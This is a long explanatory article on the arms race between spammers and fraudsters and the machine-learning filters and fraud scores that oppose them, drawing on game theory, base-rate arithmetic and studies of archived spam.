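# Machine-learning contests in spam, fraud and bot detection, and what they show about AI attackers and defenders

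## How filters, fraud scores and bot tests work, and what would count as a settled contest

Spam filters, card-fraud scores and the checks that websites run on their visitors all sort a stream of events into legitimate and malicious ones, quickly and mostly without human review. Since the late 1990s the people who build them have relied on machine learning, in which a program derives the sorting rule from past examples instead of a person writing it by hand. Abusers respond by rewording the message, spreading stolen cards over more shops, or scripting a bot to move the mouse as a person would, and some have taken up machine learning themselves. After about three decades, this is one of the longest records of automated attack against automated defence. Whether either side has won depends a good deal on what one counts.

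### Who attacks, who defends, who pays

In email spam, the attackers are senders of unsolicited bulk mail, and the defenders are mailbox providers and companies that sell filters. Spammers earn money from sales of the advertised goods or, in scams, from the victims themselves. Sending costs so little that they can profit even when very few recipients respond. The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), put the response rate at 15 per million at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants behind them grossed about $200 million worldwide.

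Payment fraud pits criminals against banks, card networks and payment processors. The criminal either uses stolen card details or talks the victim into sending the money, which is called an authorised payment scam. Who bears the loss depends on the means of payment, and it is not always the company that runs the fraud detector. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another) in 2024. For cards, European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* puts the customers' share at about 38%, with the card issuers covering the rest.

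Advertising fraud exploits payment per view or per click. The owner of a website or app, or a middleman, uses programs to "view" or click the advertisements and collects the fees. Advertising platforms and verification firms try to filter out the fakes, and the advertiser pays for any they miss. A platform that takes a cut of every view has mixed motives, because it also earns money from the fakes it misses.

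The bot contest is the broadest. Its attackers run automated programs that open fake accounts, try out stolen passwords, copy content or buy up tickets for resale. Website operators defend against these programs, and the losses fall on both the operators and their real users. The operators' two main tools are the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and risk scoring, which rates visitors on background signals such as device, history and behaviour without showing a test.

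### From a message to a verdict, and back

Apart from the CAPTCHA, these defences share one mechanism. Software first turns the event into features, a list of properties it can measure. A model trained on past events that people have labelled good or bad then turns the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Engineers later retrain the model on new labels. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the early learned spam filters. Its features were the words in a message, about 35 telltale phrases such as "FREE!", and about 20 other properties, including the type of sender's address and the hour of arrival. Payment systems use more features. According to *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the fraud detector at the payment company Stripe, the system uses over 1,000 characteristics per payment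 and decides in under 100 milliseconds.

Graham's spam filter is small enough to work by hand. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones and counted how often each word occurred in either pile. A word's spam probability is its frequency in the spam, divided by the sum of that frequency and twice its frequency in the good mail. (The doubling tilts the filter towards letting mail through.) A word that occurs 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the good mail gets 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. No word can score below 0.01 or above 0.99, and a word the filter has no record of gets 0.4. For a new message the filter picks the fifteen words furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them by a formula that Graham, in *Probability*, spells out for probabilities a, b, c and so on:

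P = abc… / (abc… + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)…)

Suppose the message reads "Sorry madam, very valuable investment." In Graham's own data, those words have rounded scores of 0.08, 0.99, 0.15, 0.82 and 0.86. "Sorry" and "very" lower the message's spam score, and the other three raise it. The product of the five scores is 0.00838, and the product of their complements is 0.000197. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives the message a score of 0.977. Graham's threshold was 0.9, so the message goes to the spam folder. Sahami and colleagues required 0.999, because losing a good message is worse than reading a bad one, so under their threshold it would reach the inbox.

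Now the spammer writes "m4dam". The filter has no record of the string and gives it a spam probability of 0.4, so the message's score drops to 0.22 and it gets through. But some recipients press the delete-as-spam button. After a handful of reports, the new string, which never occurs in honest mail, has a probability of 0.99, and the score returns to 0.977. Graham expected this and thought a disguised spelling would end up as stronger evidence of spam than the plain word. In this retraining loop, the attacker gains a window of time whose length depends on how quickly labels arrive.

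The method is called naive Bayes. It combines evidence using Bayes's theorem, and it is naive because it treats words as if they occurred independently within spam and within good mail. They don't, and Sahami and colleagues conceded that the resulting probabilities were not very accurate, but the filter still sorted mail well. On later messages held back for testing, it caught 94.3% of the junk using words alone, and 98.3% with the extra features, when it also lost no good mail. The test set had only 251 messages, though, so a filter that wrongly flagged one good message in a hundred could easily have made no such errors on it.

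Getting labels is the slow part of retraining a detector. An email user can report spam at once, but an investigator often has to confirm card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) found that on a working system only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. A model scoring today's payments therefore still lacks labels for most of yesterday's frauds. The delay also hampers the criminal. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that a fraudster probing the detector has a limited supply of cards, does not learn promptly which payments aroused suspicion, and faces a model that keeps changing as it is retrained. In advertising fraud, the defender may never get a reliable label, because a fake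 view has no human viewer to report it.

Models would need retraining even if no one tried to evade them. *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering* (Fawcett, 2003), a paper from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, describes in detail concept drift, the change over time in the pattern that a model has to recognise. Some drift occurs because spam advertises different things at different times. In April 2003, a lot of spam advertised playing cards with the faces of Iraq's most wanted, but the campaign soon faded and its distinctive words lost most of their value as evidence. Other drift comes from evasion, such as writing "v.ia.g.ra" or putting nonsense code, which the reader's screen does not display, in the middle of a word. Both kinds make an older filter less accurate, so changes in spam over time do not prove that spammers are reacting to filters.

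In *Spam* (2013), the historian Finn Brunton judged that the hand-picked features of 1998 had become almost entirely wrong. In 1998, junk mail was expected to have no attachments, arrive mostly at night, and almost never come from university addresses. Spammers later sent attachments at all hours, some of them through hijacked university machines.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector's catch rate is the share of attacks it stops, and its leak rate is the share it lets through. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages, payments or visitors it wrongly stops. The base rate is the share of all events, before any filtering, that are malicious.

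If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, the base rate is 0.1%, about what Stripe reports. A detector with a 90% catch rate flags 900 of the fraudulent payments and misses 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good payments. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged payments are fraudulent.

Most of this comes from the base rate. In one mailbox that Fawcett examined, spam's share of daily mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. In Cyprus, only about 0.01% of card payments were fraudulent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). The table applies the same 90% catch rate to a million events of each kind. Its third row uses the 0.1% false positive rate that Stripe gives for its own detector. Stripe does not state a catch rate, so the 90% in that row is an assumption.

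| Traffic | Base rate | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Good events flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, lowest day in Fawcett's example | 32% | 1% | 288,000 | 6,800 | 98% |
| Payments, worked case | 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Payments, Stripe's false positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Card payments in Cyprus | 0.01% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

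This limits how aggressive a defender can be. Suppose the bank in the worked case lowers its threshold, raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% but doubling the false positive rate to 2%. The bank stops 50 more frauds and wrongly flags another 9,990 honest customers, about 200 for each extra fraud. Few shops would accept that trade-off for small purchases. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which the system that decides during the payment is set to raise few false alarms, leaving investigators to find much of the fraud afterwards.

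Email filters work with a more favorable base rate, but their mistakes do more harm. Graham thought that for most users a missed legitimate message was ten times as bad as a delivered spam, and Fawcett cites experiments that tried ratios from 1 to 100 because nobody really knew the right one. Brunton estimates that refiling a stray spam takes about four seconds, while a lost message may be a job offer. In all these cases the defender sets the threshold by what honest users will tolerate, so an attacker can get through by looking no more suspicious than the most unusual honest users.

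### Settled at which level?

A contest is settled, in the sense that matters here, if its outcome stays within a narrow band for years, even if the tactics keep changing. It is oscillating if the advantage passes back and forth between the sides. The answer can differ with the level at which one looks. At the tactic level one asks which tricks and countermeasures are in use, and a contest would be settled there if attackers and defenders went on using much the same ones year after year. At the outcome level one asks only how much harm gets through. Spammers can drop one disguise after another while the amount of spam in the inbox hardly moves. That contest is restless in its tactics and settled in its outcome. (Neither sense is the same as a game theorist's equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone.)

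Whether a contest looks settled also depends on the unit used to measure the outcome. The European Banking Authority reports that fraud stayed at around 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, while the sum lost rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion in a year. The contest looks settled as a share of payments, but losses in euros rose by a fifth, and a share published to one significant digit could hide a fair amount of movement. A steady share also doesn't show what is holding losses down. It may be chips in cards, authentication laws, the value of an old account's good history, or the cost of mounting an attack, with the learned model contributing little.

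Practitioners have read the spam record in at least three ways. In *Combating Spam*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2005) saw no end to the arms race but still counted spam among computer security's success stories, because the filters of the day worked. On this reading, the escalation is real but users are mostly spared it. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* adds that while filters had stayed a step ahead, spammers were taking up more and more of the bandwidth that everyone pays for.

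Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, was gloomier. He worked for a company that sold security products, and he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected learning filters to end the contest with spammers. For several years they did, but then, in his view, machine learning "degenerated" into a game of cat and mouse. Spammers had found that stuffing messages with random words to fool the statistics was a waste of time, so they attacked the parser, the part of the program that splits a message into words before any learning happens. Engineers had written the parser's rules by hand, and every copy of a filter read mail in the same way, so spammers soon found the holes by trial and error. For instance, they could put text inside a picture, which left the parser no words to extract.

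The third reading is a rough long-term equilibrium that takes constant work. In *Why Spam Might Be Good*, Nathaniel Borenstein, writing as chief scientist of the email security company Mimecast, said that spam fighters are "forever running in place". He reasoned that if every two years defenders halve the share of spam that gets through, and falling computing costs let spammers double their volume, users receive as much spam as before even though the filter is twice as good. For example, 2% of a million spams is 20,000, and so is 1% of two million.

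Much of this disagreement is about how much spam gets through. Zdziarski describes tactics but gives no leak rates, so his account is compatible with an inbox that stayed fairly clean throughout. The accounts differ more on why inboxes stay clean, if they do. Spammers may have run short of good moves, in which case a filter left alone for a few years should still do well, but if Borenstein is right, its performance should decline. The cause may also lie outside the filters. In *The State of Spam in 2015*, a talk from the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, Martijn Grooten (2015) agreed that defenders were handling spam very well, but his explanation began with takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and with botnet owners who had found more harmful uses for them than sending noisy spam.

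Game theory can work out whether two adapting sides would reach a stable outcome, given assumptions about what each side knows and wants. Running archived spam through old and new filters directly tests whether filters become less effective over time, although archived spam can't change in response. Independent filter tests measure the share of spam that gets through, and payment statistics measure the money lost to fraud. Both can track outcomes over years, but neither isolates the cause. Most figures for advertising fraud and fake accounts are industry estimates, often from companies that sell protection, and the trends in these estimates may be more reliable than the amounts.

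Experiments that attack a CAPTCHA or a detector show that a trick can work. Only field studies of the attackers' business can show whether attackers actually use it, and what they spend and earn. Simulations let researchers watch two learning programs adapt to each other for as many rounds as they like, but they are far simpler than the conditions a bank faces.

Published experiments also tend to overstate how well detectors work. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common errors in every one. One error is to report a measure that hides how rare attacks are. In their example, one event in a hundred is an attack, and the detector looks excellent on the usual plot of catch rate against false positive rate, but too many of its alarms are false for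 it to be useful in practice. Another error is to mix old and new samples, so that the detector trains on attacks that came later than some of those it is tested on.

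## What game theory predicts for a detector and an attacker who both adapt

Game-theoretic models of a detector and an attacker usually have a Nash equilibrium, but a large family of learning programs generally would not reach it.

### One move each

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled spam filtering as a game with explicit payoffs. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam that reaches an inbox and loses 1 for every word added or replaced. The filter's owner gains 1 unit for each message sorted correctly, loses 1 for each missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each good message thrown away.

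The filter is naive Bayes, which adds up word scores on a logarithmic scale. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total down to the threshold with the least loss of payoff. Suppose each added word lowers the payoff by 1 unit, delivery raises it by 20, and the most innocent words available each take half a point off the score. A message 6 points too high needs 12 extra words, so the spammer adds them for a net gain of 8 units. A message 12 points too high would need 24 words, which would lose more than delivery gains, so the spammer sends it unchanged.

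Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spams that such a spammer would have turned into that message. Mail padded with innocent words to score just under the old threshold becomes suspicious, because a spammer who changes no more than necessary would stop there. They tested both filters on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spams and 2,412 good messages. The table gives the results when the penalty for losing a good message is 10 units.

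| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 (20%) | not applicable |
| Adds words, at a price per word | 481 (100%) | 93 (19%) |
| Adds words, at a price per character | 477 (99%) | 94 (20%) |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 (85%) | 164 (34%) |

Padding completely defeated the ordinary filter, but a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes recovered all of the lost performance, and most of it when spammers used synonyms. This filter also blocked fewer good messages, with none blocked in the padding runs compared with two for the ordinary filter. If spammers always pad their borderline messages, an unpadded borderline message probably comes from an honest sender.

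But this filter has a large advantage. It uses exact information about the spammer's method and the penalty the spammer assigns to each change in a message, while the spammer still believes the old filter is in place. In the main experiment, each side adapts only once.

Real spammers also don't get to read the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how much spammers could learn by sending test messages to an account of their own. Their results cover linear filters, which give each feature a weight and compare the sum with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. For features that can take any value, the number of test messages needed to find a disguise that alters the spam nearly as little as possible grows only polynomially with the number of features, which is slow enough to be practical. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, a polynomial number is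 enough to find a disguise with at most twice as many changes as necessary, provided every change is equally undesirable to the spammer. No known method can efficiently work out, in every case, which of these yes-or-no features affect the filter's decision, but a spammer can beat the filter without knowing this.

The attacks took many queries, but a feasible number. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, an attacker with a list of 23,000 words needed a median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, another linear method. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. These lower medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search never got started. At one test message a second, 25,000 queries take seven hours and 261,000 take three days. If the provider retrains every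 night, the result of the slower search may be useless by the time it finishes. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against a filter that keeps changing.

### Judging a filter by where the game ends

If a defender designs a filter to block an attacker's next move, the attacker can adapt again. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, proposes judging a filter instead by its performance at equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, even if they play again. In the paper's model, the attacker commits to a disguise, taking into account how the defender will respond. The defender then observes the disguise and picks the filter that minimizes its losses from errors. An attack that gets through earns the attacker 1 unit, minus a penalty proportional to how far the disguise has moved the attack from its original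 form.

In a simulation of this game on artificial data with six features, 19% of undisguised attacks got through when false alarms and missed attacks carried equal penalties. Letting the attacker disguise attacks without penalty raised that to about 50%. With even a modest penalty for disguise, the attacker's gain per attack rose only from 0.193 to 0.204. When the penalty for a false alarm was ten times that for a missed attack, 98% of attacks got through if disguise carried no penalty, because the defender's best response was to let nearly everything pass. The simulated attacker could choose only from a limited family of disguises, so the contrast between disguise with and without a penalty is more informative than the percentages.

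Game theory suggests choosing features by how hard they are to fake. Spammers can easily change the words in a message, but it is harder for them to change the sending machine's internet address or get around internet providers that block home computers from sending mail directly. Kantarcioglu and colleagues credit address-based filtering and this blocking with cutting spam's share of email in 2005. If they are right, part of the defenders' success came from the difficulty of evasion and would have been possible even with a mediocre learning algorithm.

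### Why a predictable threshold is a weakness

The defender in that model responds to a disguise it has already seen. When neither side sees the other's choice in advance, a fixed rule becomes a liability, because an attacker can work out its limits and stay just inside them. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) reports that fraudsters at Amazon probe for holes and then tend to cluster just below the line at which the company would investigate an order. That line depends on the order's price. With invented figures of a 10% profit margin, $5 for an investigation and $20 for annoying an honest customer, the paper's formula lets a $50 order through up to a fraud probability of 43%, and a $500 order up to 14%.

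Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out what the defender should do about it. Their attacker chooses a behaviour v that brings a reward R(v), and pays a detection cost c_d if the defender's classifier c flags it:

U_A = R(v) − c_d · [1 if c flags v, otherwise 0]

The defender's payoff is the reverse of this, minus the cost of false alarms:

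U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · F(c)

Here p is the probability that a given visitor is an attacker, c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and F(c) is the classifier's false positive rate.

In most cases, this game has no equilibrium in which the defender sticks to one rule. The defender needs a mixed strategy, which means choosing among several rules at random with fixed probabilities. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender only needs to choose among threshold rules, each of which flags everything that would earn the attacker at least some amount t. With 20 possible behaviours, this cuts the number of candidate rules from over a million to 21.

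The defender's probabilities have to leave the attacker indifferent, so the chance of detection must rise by 1/c_d for each extra unit of reward. Suppose a malicious app can earn 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, and detection costs its owner 5 units of future business (c_d = 5). If the defender flags those levels with probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, each nets the owner 2 units. In equilibrium, the attacker imitates honest users across the most profitable behaviours, and attacks are just common enough that the value of catching them equals the cost of the false alarms. Work on malware, including *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), still draws on these results.

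The model's weak point is its assumption that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This fits a malicious app, which earns money until the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues concede that it doesn't fit ordinary spam, which earns nothing once a filter has caught it. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) call the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud as well. Their model lets the payoffs depend in any way on whether the attack succeeds, and their defender doesn't know which of several types of attacker it faces. Both sides still have to randomise, so that part of the result doesn't depend on the disputed assumption.

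Randomising can also increase the defender's own errors, though. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, showed that if a defender can efficiently learn a filter from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn to copy it. If the defender switches at random between two filters, the copy will sometimes mispredict the defender's decision. Its error rate is the share of messages on which the filters disagree, multiplied by the probability of the less-used filter. Suppose the filters err on 2% and 5% of messages and disagree on 6%. Using each half the time gives the attacker's copy an error rate of 3%, but raises the defender's own from 2% to 3.5%.

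Vorobeychik and Li found that the best policy was mostly at one of two extremes, though they had expected it to fall in between. Against highly targeted attacks, the defender should choose between filters at random with equal probability, while against indiscriminate ones it should usually use the better filter. Bulk spam is about as indiscriminate as attacks get, so an email provider may have less reason to randomise than a bank facing a patient fraudster. The benefit of randomising also shrank in their experiments as training data grew, because two well-trained filters become similar.

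### Two tactics and one filter

An invented example shows what an equilibrium means for the leak rate. An attacker can use tactic A or tactic B, and the defender can tune the filter to either. The filter leaks 1% of attacks that use the tactic it is tuned to and 40% of attacks that use the other. The attacker wants only to raise the leak rate and the defender wants only to lower it, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

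No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. At the equilibrium, each side picks between its two options with equal probability, and the leak rate averages (1% + 40%)/2, or 20.5%. Neither side can improve on that alone. If the attacker picks this way, for example, the leak rate averages 20.5% whichever filter the defender uses.

Suppose instead that the two sides take turns. The attacker moves to B, and the leak rate jumps to 40%. The defender retunes the filter, and the leak rate drops to 1%, so the attacker goes back to A. If both phases last equally long, the leak rate again averages 20.5%, although on any particular day it is either 40% or 1%.

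### Why learners can circle an equilibrium without reaching it

Dalvi and colleagues ran into a cycle of this sort when they let their game continue. In the version with added words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer padded messages with the most innocent words, so the retrained filter came to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and by the next retraining they looked innocent again. (The spammer in these rounds was reacting to a naive Bayes imitation of the real filter, which performed about as well.)

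In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that such cycles occur across a family of learning methods called "follow the regularised leader", which includes several standard algorithms. Each learner keeps a running total of what every option would have earned so far and favours the options with the highest totals. A penalty term, the regulariser, keeps it from committing entirely to one option too soon.

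The theorem applies when two players with a finite number of options play a zero-sum game, the game has an interior equilibrium (one in which both sides use every option with positive probability), and both players learn by this method, adjusting continuously. From almost every starting point, their strategies then return arbitrarily close to where they began, and do so infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Poincaré recurrence. The result still holds if the players use different regularisers or if either side's payoffs are rescaled.

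For the two-tactic game, the reason fits in a few lines. Let x be the attacker's probability of using A, and y the defender's probability of tuning the filter to A. Under multiplicative weights, a common member of the family, they change as follows:

dx/dt = 0.39 · x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = 0.39 · y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The attacker shifts towards whichever tactic the defender is neglecting, while the defender shifts towards whichever one the attacker favours. As they adapt, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. It reaches its maximum, 1/16, only at the equilibrium, so a pair that starts anywhere else never gets there. If the attacker begins by using A 90% of the time and the defender splits evenly, the product is 0.0225, and the leak rate swings between about 12.7% and 28.3% indefinitely.

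Over a long enough time, however, each side's average mix approaches the equilibrium mix, and the average leak rate approaches 20.5%. A contest could therefore oscillate from month to month and still look stable in annual statistics.

In games without an interior equilibrium, the learners gradually give up the options that no equilibrium uses and may keep cycling among the rest. They are guaranteed to stop changing their strategies only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomising.

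Even the learners' average mix may not approach the equilibrium if the payoffs keep changing. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) varies the payoffs on a regular schedule, as the stakes in payment fraud might vary with the shopping season, while the equilibrium mix stays the same. The learners still cycle. In the paper's counterexample, a game much like the one with two tactics, they move through the cycle faster when the stakes are high and slower when they are low. With the right schedule, they spend the most time in the same part of every cycle, which keeps their average away from the equilibrium.

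In the two-player case, average payoffs do converge to the mean of the equilibrium payoffs over one period. A bank whose stakes vary by season could therefore predict the average amount it loses, but might not be able to predict the unweighted average of its leak rate.

### How fast each side reacts

When the two sides take turns adapting, the average leak rate is 1% + 39% × f, where f is the share of time the filter is tuned to the wrong tactic. If the filter is mistuned for one period in every ten before the defender catches up, the average is 4.9%.

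| How the two sides behave | Leak rate over time | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random, half and half | 20.5% expected in every period | 20.5% |
| They take turns, and the defender needs half the time to catch up | swings between 40% and 1% | 20.5% |
| They take turns, and the defender catches up after one period in ten | swings between 40% and 1% | 4.9% |
| They take turns, and the defender catches up after nine periods in ten | swings between 40% and 1% | 36.1% |
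| One filter covers both tactics | steady | 2%, with more false positives |

The defender does far better at 4.9% than at equilibrium, but only because this attacker is slow. An attacker who chose a tactic by coin toss every period would hold the average at 20.5% however quickly the defender retrained. If the defender were always one period behind, an attacker who switched every period would get 40% each time until the defender noticed the pattern. The low figure therefore holds only if something keeps the attacker on the same tactic for ten periods. Perhaps it takes that long to notice that the tactic has stopped working, or perhaps a new one costs too much to build.

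The defender can also shorten its lag only so far, because of the slow labelling of card fraud that Nguyen and colleagues measured. A bank that needs ten days to catch up would get the 4.9% only if fraudsters kept each tactic for a hundred days. If they changed tactics every twenty days, the figure would return to 20.5%.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that the side that adapts more slowly has to anticipate the other's response. Suppose a provider retrains its filter every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week. A spammer then gains little by beating the current filter and should instead choose the message that will do best after the filter has responded. In the two-tactic game, that spammer gets 1% from either tactic. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammer can pick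 the tactic it isn't tuned to and collect 40%. For logistic regression, a standard scoring model, Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides prefer the defender to be faster. However, they let only the defender choose its speed, reasoning that large platforms have far more computing power and data than their users, whereas two equally equipped opponents would both want to choose their speed.

Amazon's FraudFox shows how quickly a defender can adapt. It combines the scores of several detectors and automatically adjusts their weights when a new confirmed case arrives. It gives extra weight to orders near the threshold for investigation, where fraudsters cluster, and it can discount older cases. Butler and colleagues report that fraud losses have fallen since Amazon began using it. Training takes minutes, so most of the remaining delay probably comes from waiting for cases to be confirmed.

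The last row of the table shows a filter that leaks 2% of either tactic, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. If its extra false positives do little enough harm, the game no longer has an interior equilibrium. Learners of the kind that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied would then abandon the two narrow filters, and the leak rate would settle at 2%.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 frauds in a million payments, and the broad filter raises the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, stopping 999 more honest customers. Compared with the 20.5% equilibrium, the filter prevents 185 frauds, so it is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than about 5 times as much as a wrongful stop. Compared with the fast defender's 4.9%, it prevents only 29, and the ratio has to exceed 34. A defender who retrains quickly may therefore have good reason to keep responding to individual tactics.

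### Where the assumptions give way

Real contests have more than two players. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended their theorem to networks of competitors who play zero-sum games in pairs, so adding players doesn't by itself make their strategies settle. It does make one defender's leak rate a poorer guide to total harm. A fraudster blocked by one bank can try another, which is called displacement. The first bank's figures then improve even though total fraud hasn't fallen.

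The theorems also require a fixed list of tactics. Zdziarski described how spammers began putting their text inside pictures, a new tactic that filters at the time could not counter. Recurrence implies that old tactics come back, and archived spam can show whether they do. If new tactics keep appearing, the contest may drift instead. Fiez and colleagues constructed changing games in which recurrence fails, either because the payoffs followed no regular schedule or because the equilibrium moved.

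Dalvi, Kantarcioglu and Dritsoula, each writing with colleagues, assume that both players know each other's payoffs. Follow-the-regularised-leader doesn't require this, but each learner must find out how every option would have done, including the ones it didn't use. Fraudsters see only what happens to the attempts they make, and a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was legitimate. The defender in Roussillon and Loiseau's somewhat more realistic model can learn a nearly optimal strategy from labelled examples without knowing the mix of attackers, though it still needs limits on how much damage each type can do.

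Attackers' gains do not equal defenders' losses, but zero-sum analysis can still apply. Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs its victims about a hundred times what it earns spammers, but multiplying one side's payoffs by a positive constant does not change that side's choices. False positives are also compatible with zero-sum analysis, as long as the defender's loss from them depends only on what the defender does. Dritsoula and colleagues use this fact to convert their game into an equivalent zero-sum one.

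The attacker's costs work the same way. Suppose tactic A is free and using tactic B costs the attacker the equivalent of k percentage points of leak rate. At the equilibrium, the attacker still uses B half the time, because only an even split keeps the defender indifferent between the two filters. The leak rate stays at 20.5%, but the attacker's net return falls by k/2 points. Once k passes 39, the attacker gives up B, the defender tunes the filter to A, and the leak rate drops to 1%. Attackers whose net return falls below their break-even point will quit before then. A moderate rise in the cost of one tactic may thus cut attackers' profits well before any filter test shows a change.

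Advertising fraud can break the zero-sum assumption. If a platform's cut of the revenue from fake views it misses is larger than the harm to its reputation, the platform gains when the attacker gains, and rescaling the payoffs cannot make the game zero-sum.

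## Old spam run through old and new filters

Running an old filter on later spam can test whether spammers return to old tricks, as the theorem on cycling implies. If they do, the filter should do badly at first and then recover when the tricks it was built to catch come back. If spammers keep inventing new tricks, its performance should decline without recovering.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran this test with SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules, most of them hand-written patterns, such as one that matches misspellings of "Viagra". It adds up the scores of the rules that match and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5. The researchers ran each of six releases, dated from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2.2 million messages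 from 1998 to early 2010. Bruce Guenter collected the messages by setting up bait addresses for spammers' address-harvesting programs to find and keeping whatever arrived, as described in Guenter's *SPAM Archive*.

The rules themselves changed quickly. The July 2003 release dropped 347 of the 655 rules from the previous October and added 283 new ones.

### Each release fits the spam that came before it

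Guerra and colleagues measured how each release aged by counting how many of its new rules matched the average message in each year. For five of the six releases, the count fell after the release date. The sixth, from 2009, was too recent to judge. The count fell more slowly for the 2002 release than for the others, so some old tricks evidently lasted a long time.

The researchers then applied each release's full set of rules to find which release matched the most rules in each message. The January 2007 release matched the most rules in over 65% of spam from 2006, but in under 30% of spam from 2007. In 2010, the 2009 release matched the most rules in about 60% of messages and the 2007 release in more than 15%, while older releases matched the most in the rest.

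The 2007 release was also doing better again in 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed a gap in the newest rules and gone back to an earlier tactic. That would be a genuine cycle, but the evidence for it is a single upturn at the end of the series, and the 2010 data cover only January and February.

Some of the steep fall between 2006 and 2007 may also reflect a change in one of Guenter's traps rather than in spammers' behaviour. The trap accepted mail to any name at its domain, and in 2006 it took in so much duplicate spam that he shut it down. That spam weighs heavily in the 2006 figures, and his total for 2007 is lower because of the shutdown. Being the best match is also a weak kind of success, since several releases may comfortably catch the same message.

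### Tricks that died and tricks that spread

The averages hide large differences between individual tricks. The table gives some of the most extreme cases from Guerra and colleagues.

| What the rule looks for | Release that introduced it | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badly faked Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| An invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
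| A subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| A sending computer that gives a string of numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Half of the ten tricks that grew most after detection concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one. Odd identification is typical of hijacked home computers, and spammers were moving to botnets during these years. A spammer can easily stop writing in capitals, but giving up hijacked machines would mean losing a very cheap way to send mail. The growth of these five tricks may therefore have had little to do with whether filters checked for them.

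Calton Pu and Steve Webb had already sorted tricks this way in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They called a trick extinct if its use fell to zero or nearly so, coexisting if its use held steady despite detection, and complex if its use fluctuated or mixed the two patterns. According to Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Pu and Webb classed 48% of 495 tricks as extinct, 13% as coexisting and 39% as complex. Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages received in South Africa and classed 51% of tricks as extinct, 31% as coexisting and 18% as complex.

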